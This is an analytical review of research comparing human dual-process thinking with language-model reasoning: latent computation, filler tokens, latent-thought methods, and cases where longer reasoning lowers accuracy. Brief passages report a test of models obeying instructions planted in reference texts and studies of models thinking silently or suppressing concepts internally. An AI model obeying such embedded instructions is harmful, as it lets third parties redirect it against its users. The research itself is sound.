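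Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, looked for two ways of organizing knowledge. They built three networks of connections between about 12,000 words. For System 1, they linked each word to the words that first come to mind, such as "doctor" to "sick". For System 2, they linked each word to words in its definition, such as "medicine", and to related categories, such as "neurologist". They did this for people and for two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

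The three human networks were distinct enough that merging any of them would lose information, but the models' networks were not. Abramski and colleagues concluded from this that models lack some human knowledge of categories.

However, the human networks may differ from one another partly because they came from different sources. The associations came from thousands of volunteers, while the definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database of English. Each model produced all three of its own sets. The networks also represent stored knowledge, and a person can recall a definition without deliberating. The study doesn't support the claim that models share the structure of human thought, but it is only weak evidence against that claim.

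### Sorting tasks into System 1 and System 2

The labels might still be useful for classifying tasks. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models' ratings of their own work predict their mistakes. Twelve models completed 38 tasks and, after each answer, rated from 1 to 10 features such as their confidence, their ability and the effort involved. Three other models classified each task as System 1 or System 2, and by four other schemes, such as the type of knowledge required. A majority vote determined each label, and agreement among the three models was moderate.

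The researchers scored each type of rating by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a more favorable rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the ratings are no better than chance, and 1 means they separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Ratings predicted failure better on System 1 tasks than on System 2 tasks. Confidence and ability were more often the best predictors on System 1 tasks, while effort was the best predictor on most tasks that required complex reasoning. The models' effort ratings were also higher, and their confidence ratings lower, on System 2 tasks.

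This result is about how predictable failures are, and it doesn't mean that models answered more System 1 questions correctly. Overall, predictability did not differ significantly between the standard and hard task sets.

The labels therefore captured a useful distinction, but perhaps not one specific to dual-process theory. The other schemes revealed similar differences, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the main divide is between retrieving information and reasoning about it. The labels also describe what a task seems to demand, not how a model performs it. For example, a reasoning model may write a long chain of thought for a "System 1" task.

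Larger models gave lower effort ratings than smaller ones on the same tasks, as one would expect if the ratings reflected how hard a task was for a particular model. But a model may also have learned from its training text which kinds of question people call difficult, and the researchers leave open whether the ratings involve any self-monitoring.

### People and models on step-by-step analogies

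*Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models more directly by giving both the same word puzzles. Each puzzle combined two analogies, such as "library is to book as stable is to horse" and "story is to building as layer is to cake". Participants saw "library" and "story" together, then "building" and "book" in a random order, then "stable" and "layer". To choose the missing pair, "horse" and "cake", they had to work out which words belonged together. This example is misleading because "library" seems to go with "building" and "story" with "book". In easier puzzles, the correct pairs were also the most similar in meaning.

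The 26 human participants were slower and less accurate on the misleading puzzles. Some could press keys to color the words by one possible pairing or the other, which let them consider the pairings one at a time. They used the keys more on misleading puzzles. Those who looked longer at the correct pairing did better, but this doesn't prove that looking at it helped, since they may have stayed with it because they had already recognized it as correct.

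The researchers tested several older Llama models. Those that were good at single analogies also did worse on misleading puzzles, so similar words interfered with both people and models. Early trials with chain-of-thought prompts have not settled whether writing out steps helps models overcome this interference. Models did worse when they had to write out both possible pairings before answering.

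Another result fits poorly with the System 1 and System 2 labels. The researchers also gave models two analogies at once without mixing up the words. If the two don't interfere, a model that solves 80% of single analogies should solve both about 64% of the time. Two of the three best models did worse than this kind of calculation predicted. In people, a second task is supposed to disrupt slow thinking and leave intuition largely intact. But the second analogy disrupted answers that the models gave without writing any steps, which researchers usually call System 1.

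## Whether language models have something like unconscious thought

When a model answers without writing any steps, any work it does takes place in its layers. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought*, compare this hidden work with the unconscious thought that Dijksterhuis and Nordgren described in people. They adopt the theory's idea that internal processing handles complex problems more efficiently. They cite the 2006 article that set out the theory but none of the failed replications. They want reasoning models to write shorter, less expensive chains of thought without losing accuracy.

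### A prompt for "unconscious" reasoning

Their method is a prompt whose central instruction is "Process and solve problems fully in your hidden layer thinking". Most of the other instructions are about brevity. The model should give the bare minimum answer, add one line of reasoning only where clarity requires it, use symbols and leave out articles. Under the prompt's scoring rule, the model gains one point for each token saved and loses 100 for each mistake. Taken literally, this rule favors guessing whenever working out the answer would take more than 100 tokens.

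Gong and colleagues tested the prompt against an ordinary request to think step by step on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and QwQ-32B. The table shows averages across the four models. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school word problems, while MathQA and AQuA contain multiple-choice problems that need more algebra.

| Test | Correct, step by step (%) | Correct, "unconscious" (%) | Tokens, step by step | Tokens, "unconscious" |
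|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.25 | 93.95 | 625.63 | 211.17 |
| SVAMP | 92.75 | 94.60 | 323.72 | 169.21 |
| MathQA | 88.25 | 83.28 | 933.99 | 517.59 |
| AQuA | 89.50 | 81.78 | 824.04 | 519.86 |
| Average | 91.19 | 88.40 | 676.85 | 354.46 |

The prompt cut the average answer length almost in half and lowered average accuracy by 2.79 percentage points. Gong and colleagues call the accuracy comparable, which is fair for the word problems but not for the algebra, where it fell by 5 points on one test and nearly 8 on the other. The reported SVAMP average is also wrong. The four models scored 90.07, 93.90, 94.00 and 97.00, which average 93.74, not 94.60. Correcting this lowers the overall average to about 88.2%.

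Individual models differed a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its MathQA answers from 296 tokens to 73, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 70%. QwQ-32B did slightly better with the new prompt on all four tests, but it still wrote about 1,440 tokens per MathQA problem, so it hardly reasoned silently. Every step-by-step score for a single model is a whole percentage, which is consistent with 100 questions per test, so gains as small as QwQ's could be chance.

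The results don't show that the models moved their reasoning into hidden layers. A model's layers process every token regardless of the prompt. Gong and colleagues tested the two halves of their prompt separately. The half with the instruction to think in hidden layers gave 88.61% accuracy with 466 tokens, and the other half gave 87.38% with 447. But the first half also asked for minimal answers, so no condition tested the hidden-layer instruction alone. An older prompt that only asks for step-by-step thinking in at most 45 words averaged 88.50% with 446 tokens, which suggests that a request for brevity is enough to produce most of the effect. Some of the "unconscious" answers also include the working, such as "12 - 7 = 5".

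The results also don't bear on unconscious thought theory. Math problems have exact rules, and Gong and colleagues note that the theory favors conscious thought for simple, rule-based problems. The theory could therefore explain the losses on algebra, but so could the ordinary view that hard math problems need to be worked out. Unconscious thought is also supposed to take extra minutes, whereas this prompt makes the model answer sooner, more like the people who rated the apartments immediately.

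### Text, hidden states or extra computation

Language models carry out some steps without writing them down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to 8. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports finding an internal pattern for "spider" partway through Claude's computation. When researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6. Researchers call these unwritten steps toward an answer latent reasoning.

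It is harder to say how much latent reasoning contributes when a model also writes a chain of thought. Writing more changes the text that the model can read, its internal states and the amount of computation, all at once. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, sets out three hypotheses:

- **The written text does the work.** Internal states are needed to produce the text, but the answer depends on what the text contains.
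- **Internal states do the work.** The text reports them only partly, and sometimes wrongly.
- **Extra computation does the work.** It matters little whether the model spends it on sensible text, hidden steps or repeated attempts.

In the lily-pad problem, a model may write that 48 minus 1 is 47 before answering. If the answer depends on this written calculation, changing the 47 to 46 should change the answer, and equally long text about something else should not help. If the answer depends on internal states, altering them should change it even when the text stays the same. If only the amount of computation matters, the irrelevant text should help about as much as the calculation.

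Wang proposes comparing six conditions. One is a baseline, one changes the meaning of the written reasoning, and one changes the model's internal states. Two more are controls, one for each change, that use the same amount of computation without the targeted content. The sixth only adds computation.

In Wang's own tests, the best approach depended on the task when all approaches used equal resources. Methods that work on internal states led by 1.9 percentage points on GSM8K-Platinum, a revised set of school math problems. Written reasoning led by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents. Extra computation led by 3.4 points on harder math problems, and no approach was clearly best on a programming test.

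These results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Internal states won on only one of the four public tests, and the margins were small. HotpotQA also favored written text by design, because success there depended on a visible plan for finding documents. Interventions provide better evidence for internal states. On the school math problems, disabling the states Wang had identified lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than a sham intervention did. Wang therefore recommends studying internal states by default, but does not claim that they explain every task.

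### Thinking over dots

A simpler way to separate text from computation is to put filler with no content, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. The small models that Jang and colleagues tested did better on multiple-choice questions with such filler.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, noted that two older commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, scored the same with filler as without it, but warned against assuming that larger models would be equally limited. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that several newer models did benefit. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, with no written reasoning allowed, counting to 300 as filler raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem five times worked equally well. On generated arithmetic,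 however, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%.

Written reasoning helped far more than filler. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems with 12,000 reasoning tokens, but only about 50% with filler, whether it counted to 300 or to 3,000.

The models' structure helps explain this. At each filler position, a model can use results computed in lower layers at earlier positions, but it cannot send a result from its top layer back to the bottom. Filler therefore lets a model do more computation in parallel without letting it take more steps in sequence. If the model instead writes out a result such as "47", that result goes back to the bottom layer as input, and the next step can build on it.

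*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute while processing filler. One task was to solve chains of equations, such as finding 3da − 79 when ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. The intermediate results are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. With filler, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%.

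Such gains did not come from the amount of text alone. When the task was to add a number to a remembered fact, such as Mozart's age at death, dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72%, but scrambled numbers or letters gave about 10 points less. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, because a model cannot work on a question at positions that come before it.

Brauer and colleagues then checked which words the internal states at the dots would produce if the model stopped there. When DeepSeek had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared early in the dots, the second later, and the total just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the two numbers still appeared but the total did not, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

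To test whether the model used these values, the researchers copied the internal states at the dots from one problem into another. In the task with one remembered fact, the model then gave the first problem's answer 13% of the time, and that answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates. This is good evidence that the internal states held specific results that affected the answer, because a general benefit from more computation would not explain the change.

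Even so, the model did not seem to be silently reciting a chain of thought. In the equation task, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same layer order as when the model answered immediately. When it wrote out its steps, by contrast, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues base this comparison on a visual summary of a single task, so it is only suggestive.

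All their tasks also had intermediate results that researchers could name, such as 81 or "tungsten". Someone weighing legroom against mileage may not reach any such result. These experiments leave open whether more hidden computation would help a model choose among cars with twelve properties each.

### Replacing written steps with vectors

Some developers build models to reason at length without words. Normally, a model turns its last internal state into a single token before the next pass and loses most of the information in that state. A method called Coconut feeds the state itself back in as the next input. Soft Thinking feeds back a blend of possible tokens. If the model gives "half" a probability of 0.6 and "double" 0.4, the next input is a 60/40 mixture of the two. Both methods send results back to the bottom layer, which filler dots don't do. Their supporters hope that one such "latent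 thought" can replace several written steps and keep more than one line of reasoning open.

Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, audited six such methods by asking whether latent thoughts have four properties that these claims require:

- **Causality:** putting the latent thought in place of the written reasoning leaves the model's later predictions unchanged.
- **Minimality:** it keeps what the answer needs and drops the rest of the question.
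- **Separability:** questions with different answers have distinguishable latent thoughts.
- **Stability:** it does not depend on the wording of the answer, and it preserves the model's uncertainty between possible answers.

The measure of causality compares predictions made with the written reasoning to predictions made without it. If D is the distance between them, the share of the reasoning that a latent thought recovers is

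R = 1 − D(with the latent thought) / D(with nothing in its place).

If removing the written steps shifts the predictions by 2.0, and inserting a latent thought reduces the shift to 0.5, then R is 0.75. Seddik and Fard also tried random vectors and latent thoughts from other questions, because a model might react to the presence of extra vectors rather than to their content.

Three methods that work without extra training failed on all four properties. Their latent thoughts recovered little of the reasoning, and no more than latent thoughts from a different question did. The latent thoughts seemed to encode the question rather than the reasoning. Trained methods did better. CODI and SIM-CoT passed on everything except minimality, and CoLaR passed on separability and stability. The trained models were small and solved school math problems, so larger models might do better or worse.

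Seddik and Fard also cite three audits from 2026 in which accuracy stayed the same when the model bypassed its latent thoughts. A correct answer after hidden steps is therefore not evidence that those steps produced it. The human experiments had a similar weakness, because a good choice after three minutes on a two-back task doesn't show that the participant weighed up the apartments during those minutes.

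### Hidden reasoning during another task

One experiment with Claude comes fairly close to a distraction task. Anthropic asked Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. Claude wrote only the sentence, but its internal states contained "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

The researchers first looked for patterns inside Claude that make particular words more likely to appear later in the text. They call these patterns, collectively, the J-space. It holds only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10% of Claude's internal activity. When they removed its contents, Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero.

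In another test, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote correct Spanish.

Much of the computation that a model doesn't write down runs like a practiced skill, but a small part holds intermediate results that many other parts of the network can use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who report these findings in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare this small part to conscious access in people, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. They also note differences from the brain. For instance, information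 moves forward through a model's layers in a single pass, whereas the neuroscience theory they draw on relies on signals that loop back.

This arrangement doesn't match unconscious thought theory well. The theory assigns complex problems to the process with more capacity, but Claude's multi-step reasoning depended on the J-space, which has little. This is closer to dual-process theories, in which reasoning depends on a small working memory. But weighing up apartments is a different task from multi-step reasoning, and Claude might manage it without the J-space, as it did with many multiple-choice questions.

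The copying task differs from human distraction too. The two-back task left people no attention for the apartments, whereas copying a sentence is easy for Claude, and Claude had explicit instructions to do the sum at the same time. The experiment shows that Claude can do hidden work during another task, but not that the time spent copying improves its answer.

It does suggest that an instruction to think silently, like the one Gong and colleagues used, can affect a model's internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in every model tested. When told to think about a word such as "aquariums" while writing an unrelated sentence, the models represented that word internally. The representation was weaker when they were told not to think about the word.

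It is less clear how well models can avoid thinking about a concept when told to. Anthropic found that a forbidden concept was still much more active than an unmentioned one. But according to *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), a broader study by Kowalski and colleagues found that a forbidden concept was no easier to detect than if the prompt had never mentioned it.

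### Do models think only by association?

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this counts as thinking. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang (2024) argue that it does not, because thinkers are mostly rational and language models, if they were thinkers, would not be. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that a student who draws a wrong conclusion has still drawn one, so even a consistently irrational reasoner thinks. They hold that if models think at all, they probably think only by association. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, similarly argue that models generate text from learned associations and only appear to infer explanations from evidence.

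In an association, one thought brings up another because the two are linked, as "Paris" brings up "France". In an inference, a person moves from one belief to another that it supports, as from "it rained last night" to "the ground is wet". Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish the two by what can change them. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a fish dish, may still feel sick at the smell of it after learning that poison in the sauce was the cause. The information doesn't break the association, which weakens instead through extinction, when the smell keeps occurring without the sickness, or through counterconditioning, when the smell is paired with something pleasant.

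Their argument has two premises:

1. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a step in someone's thinking, and reasons cannot, that step is probably associative.
2. Only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change the steps in a language model's thinking.

To defend the second premise, they review the ways people change models' behavior. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". After more training on ordinary text, it stops, which they count as extinction. When human raters give low scores to replies such as "that's a stupid question", the model learns to avoid them, which they count as counterconditioning. They set aside raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, because it does not target any particular step.

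Conversation is the hard case, because a user can tell a model that Baltimore is not in Texas and the model will change its answer. Gottlieb and colleagues deny that the model is responding to a reason. They argue that acting for a reason requires believing it. A model's beliefs would be stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, and these do not change during a chat.

An associative mind of this kind would not have unconscious thought in Dijksterhuis's sense either. In his theory, unconscious thought serves a goal and weighs facts by their importance, and an association such as the one between "Paris" and "France" does neither.

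The assumption about where beliefs are stored is the weakest part of the argument. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting memories, yet can hear that Baltimore is not in Texas and draw the right conclusion a moment later. Models also hold temporary information in the internal states they compute from the conversation. When Anthropic replaced "France" with "China" in those states, Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency changed to match, although its weights stayed the same. This looks much like using a belief, though a defender of the argument could describe it as four associations with "China".

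Gottlieb and colleagues also concede that learning from examples in a prompt does not look much like association. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can pair 4 with 9, apparently by working out that y = 2x + 1. The equations that Brauer and colleagues used are also hard to explain by association. They contained random numbers and invented variable names, so no existing link between "da" and 81 could have supplied the value.

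Solving such problems doesn't prove that a model applies formal rules, which some philosophers consider necessary for inference. Gottlieb and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 suggesting that models of this kind handle variables and combine parts differently from a rule-following system. But the philosopher Cameron Buckner regards inference as a refined form of association that doesn't require formal rules. One of his examples is a group of lions that normally avoid giraffes but have learned that they can safely attack one stuck in a sandy riverbed. If he is right, a model that thinks entirely by association could still make inferences.

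## When longer reasoning raises or lowers accuracy

Language models can do some reasoning without writing it out, but they usually do far better on math when they write down their steps. Longer reasoning helps much less on some other tasks, and on a few it has made models less accurate. These differences are clearest on tasks with checkable answers, because nobody has to judge whether a longer answer is better.

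### Where reasoning helps most

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as reversing a string, obeying a formatting rule or counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four similar ones. The researchers kept only questions that some model had got wrong at least once, and only families whose first question was solved by at least three out of four people. Each model answered every question six times at a high effort setting and six times at a low one.

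The main score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. This magnifies small differences in accuracy. If errors are independent, a model that is right 99% of the time will get all 16 right about 85% of the time, while one that is right 97% of the time will do so about 61% of the time. The table shows the score for five of the models.

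| Model | Reasoning tokens, low → high effort | Math and symbols (%) | Vision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 57.2 → 98.3 | 83.7 → 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 55.1 → 97.5 | 66.8 → 69.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 → 6,340 | 43.9 → 85.3 | 35.9 → 55.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 → 9,852 | 95.8 → 97.5 | 81.8 → 77.3 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 601 → 13,775 | 85.5 → 93.3 | 62.1 → 47.9 |

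All 18 models did better on math and symbols at high effort. For the best models, reasoning mostly removed occasional slips. Across the whole test, GPT-6.2 Astra's share of correct single answers rose only from 94.9% to 97.8%.

A little reasoning often brings most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 55.0% of single questions correctly with no reasoning tokens, 81.3% with about 1,000 and 83.8% with about 3,500. The three models in the table that gained most on math wrote almost nothing at low effort, while Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen wrote several hundred tokens and had less room to improve. Smaller models can need more reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 752 tokens at low effort, and its math accuracy still rose from 21.1% to 70.3% at its highest setting.

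Longer reasoning now appears to help with more kinds of tasks than Sprague and colleagues found in 2024, when chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with math and symbolic problems and did little for most others. On the language and reasoning questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which cover causes, common sense and implied meaning, Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 34.5% to 78.1% at high effort, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 88.9%. These figures are rough because there were only 18 families of such questions, but several other models also made large gains.

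*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use more computation: extending one chain of thought, producing many complete answers and voting on them, and searching over partly finished solutions. These methods fail in different ways. On a yes-or-no question, for example, majority voting lowers accuracy when each answer is more likely to be wrong than right. With five independent answers, the majority is right 68% of the time if each answer has a 60% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

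*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that extra computation in long reasoning chains helps most when it produces new, relevant lines of thought and there is a reliable way to pick out the good ones. Math suits this well because a model can often check an answer by substituting it into the problem.

### Why pictures are different

Extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks. Averaged over the 18 models, high effort raised the score by 28.5 points on questions about satisfying constraints and 26.2 points on following symbolic procedures, but by only 2.0 points on interpreting arrows and 1.9 on counting objects.

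Eight of the 18 models scored lower on vision at high effort. Seven of them dropped by less than five points, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen dropped by 14. The vision score is based on 51 families, and the error range for Gemini 4 Hydrogen's score at high effort is about 35% to 61%. Its drop is a reason to doubt that more effort improves its vision score, but weak evidence that more effort lowers it.

This is probably because a chain of thought can only use what the model has already extracted from the image. If the model has missed one of five mugs, writing "one, two, three, four" repeats the mistake. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) supports this with puzzles in the style of ARC, a test of working out a rule from pairs of colored grids. The researchers separated perceiving the grids from reasoning about them. In one set of 38 errors, 32 came from misperceiving a grid, and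 fixing perception alone raised scores substantially.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) uses picture questions that supposedly need no step-by-step derivation. Letting models crop and zoom to look again did not fully correct their mistakes.

Whether a task takes effort for a person was a poor guide to whether a model would need to reason. The small gains on perception fit the labels System 1 and System 2, since perception is fast and automatic in people. But models gained least from reasoning on counting, which people do deliberately, often by pointing at each object. The order of difficulty also differed between people and models. When Kelly and colleagues gave people a larger pool of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on math and symbols (76%). The models were most accurate on math and symbols (98%) and least accurate on vision (83%). The two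 sets of questions were not identical, so only the order is comparable.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy

Hu and colleagues review several studies that found an inverted U, in which accuracy rises as reasoning gets longer, reaches a peak and then falls. They also report that wrong answers often come with longer chains of thought than right ones. That doesn't prove the length caused the errors, because a model may write more when it can't solve the problem.

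Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first method, they gave the model a token budget, such as 1,024 or 4,096, and a phrase ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". For OpenAI's models, they set reasoning effort to low, medium or high instead. In the second method, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

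Comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question prevents hard questions from distorting the result. But it doesn't show whether writing more causes errors or models write more when they are already going wrong. Assigning models a length budget gives better evidence of cause, although the models followed their budgets only loosely and the wording of the prompt changed along with the budget.

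The simplest task was to count two things. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add one to five distractors, and then ask how many fruits there are. The answer was always 2. The distractors were either statements about probabilities and other numbers or snippets of Python code, with 2,500 questions for each kind.

The logic task used 200 "zebra puzzles", with grids ranging from 5×5 to 8×8. In these puzzles, the solver uses clues to work out who is in which position and has which property. The table shows the results for three leading models of the time.

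| Task | Model | Length assigned | Length left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, number distractors | Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Fell similarly |
| | DeepSeek R1 | No such fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| | OpenAI o3 | Stable | Fell slightly |
| Counting, code distractors | Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Fell, but less |
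| | DeepSeek R1 | No clear change | No clear change |
| | OpenAI o3 | Rose | Rose with one distractor, mixed with more |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4 | Rose, fell, then recovered | Fell |
| | DeepSeek R1 | Fell | Fell most |
| | OpenAI o3 | Mostly no clear change | Fell |

Claude Opus 4's counting results are the best evidence that longer reasoning caused errors, because its accuracy fell even when the researchers set the reasoning length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell further, from 70% to 30%, but only when the model determined its own reasoning length. That drop is harder to interpret, because the longest answers may have been the ones in which R1 had already started to use the distractors.

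The logic puzzles raise the same problem. The researchers estimated that even an 8×8 grid takes only about 6,400 of the 16,000 tokens allowed if every deduction is right the first time. The shortest answers tended to work through the clues systematically. The longest ones often tried every possible arrangement and went back over deductions that were already correct. This extra reasoning might lead a model to a wrong answer, or a model might produce it because it has failed to find the solution.

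A variant of the counting task imitated famous paradoxes. One question stated the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were, which was 1. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse with larger assigned reasoning budgets, and their reasoning typically began by naming the paradox. But adding irrelevant math raised accuracy, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the added math made the paradox harder to recognize, so the models were less likely to apply its known solution.

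The third task was to predict students' grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, from habits such as sleep, study time and stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation to the real grades. Claude Opus 4's predictions followed study time fairly closely without reasoning, but depended more on sleep and stress when it reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini became less accurate as their reasoning budgets grew, while Qwen3-32B became more accurate and several others showed no clear trend.

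These changes may have been small, because the researchers counted a trend whenever the typical error changed by more than 0.05 on the ten-point scale and the margins of error did not overlap. The task was also hard to reason about, because nothing in the prompt showed which habits mattered for these students. When the researchers added 8 or 16 students with their real grades to the prompt, every model's errors shrank, and for nearly all the models, longer reasoning stopped increasing the error.

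This is the closest parallel in these experiments to unconscious thought theory. According to the theory's weighting principle, conscious thought shifts weight toward reasons that are easy to put into words, such as that a student might get poor grades because of tiredness or stress. But the more accurate predictions came from a model that answered at once, with no period of distraction, and a few examples were enough to correct the weighting.

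Gema and colleagues had to build special tasks to find these effects. On standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant information added, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer. Developers have since replaced all the models that Gema and colleagues tested, and no one seems to have published a rerun on the leading models of 2026. The results show that longer reasoning could lower leading models' accuracy in 2025, but they don't show how often it does so in current models.

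### Newer evidence

Tasks about letters are difficult for language models because a token may cover several letters. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on tasks such as counting characters and recognizing palindromes. They ran two of the models with reasoning on and off. For Gemma4-31B, reasoning made almost no difference on the four tasks where scores were already high.

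Reasoning raised or lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on palindromes depending on whether the prompt contained examples. With no examples, reasoning raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. With one example, it lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 81.9%, and with four, from 95.2% to 88.6%. Each figure covers 800 strings, and the drop with four examples is far too large to be chance.

Reasoning also has mixed effects on riddles that depend on common sense. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) includes questions such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 3.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 26.7 points on questions about social intent but fell by the same amount on questions about simple physics.

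Those category results are very uncertain because each category has only five questions. Tang reports ten runs per question but also 300 answers per model, which would mean three runs of the 100 questions. The scores also fit three runs, since 26.7% is 4 out of 15 answers. One physics question going from always right to always wrong, plus one more error, would account for the whole drop.

Distracting instructions may be a more lasting problem. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests whether models ignore instructions that happen to appear in a reference text. Turning on reasoning made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this. It helped only larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. This suggests that models may need a certain level of ability before reasoning helps them filter out distractions, but the two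 groups differed in design as well as size.

By contrast, *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) found no such loss of accuracy on control questions with definite answers. Bogdan preregistered the study, fixing the hypothesis and analysis before collecting the data. Seven models answered questions with five randomly assigned reasoning lengths, from none to unlimited. Accuracy fell only on questions without a settled answer, such as ethical dilemmas and one-off forecasts. Together with the *Humanity's First Exam* results, this makes a general decline on checkable questions unlikely. Losses on those questions seem to require something more specific, such as a distractor, a misleading example or a very long calculation.

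### What the explanations predict

Researchers have offered several explanations for why longer reasoning can lower accuracy. The explanations differ in when they predict a loss and in what should prevent it.

| Explanation | When accuracy should fall | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | The prompt contains tempting but irrelevant material | Removing that material |
| Errors at each step | The solution takes many steps | Fewer steps, or reliable checks |
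| Limits of attention | The model must keep track of a changing state over a long text | Handing the tracking to a program |
| Loss of a good first answer | The model would have been right at once | Stopping sooner |

Distraction is the explanation that best fits the counting tasks. Adding an apple and an orange doesn't take a long calculation, so accumulated errors alone can't explain the mistakes. Distraction may also explain the logic puzzle results. With assigned effort, o3 improved only on the 8×8 grids, which were the largest but also the only ones without distracting clues. If the number of steps had been the main problem, those grids should have had the worst results.

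But on the paradox questions, adding more irrelevant material helped. This shows that accuracy depends on whether something in the prompt suggests the wrong method, not on how much irrelevant material it contains. Current models still make this kind of mistake. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had overlooked a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise.

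Calling these errors System 1 or System 2 makes them harder to predict. Claude Opus 4's quick answers were nearly perfect, while distractors misled its slow ones. The popular version of the theory predicts the opposite, that irrelevant cues mislead fast thinking and slow thinking corrects it. Recognizing a famous paradox is a typical System 1 process, yet here it caused errors through a long written solution. Evans and Stanovich's careful version of the theory allows for slow thinking that goes wrong, but it doesn't predict that irrelevant numbers would cause such errors more in Claude than in o3.

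**Errors at each step** can produce an inverted U even without distraction. Suppose a model can solve a problem in 2 large steps, 10 medium ones or 50 tiny ones, with error rates of 30%, 2% and 1% per step. It would get every step right 49%, 82% and 61% of the time, respectively. Splitting the problem helps at first because smaller steps are easier, but over many steps the small risks add up. In 2026, Wu and colleagues explained the inverted U by this accumulation of errors, and reported that the best length is shorter for more capable models.

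This account may also explain the palindrome result, although Larni and colleagues don't propose it. They report that with four examples in the prompt, reasoning lowered Qwen's success on palindromes from 90.75% to 77.25%, while its success on other strings rose slightly, to 100%. To confirm that "rotavator" is a palindrome, a model has to match four pairs of letters, and one mistake makes it wrongly answer "no". A string that isn't a palindrome usually has several mismatches, so one mistake rarely changes the answer. The account doesn't explain why reasoning helped when the prompt had no examples.

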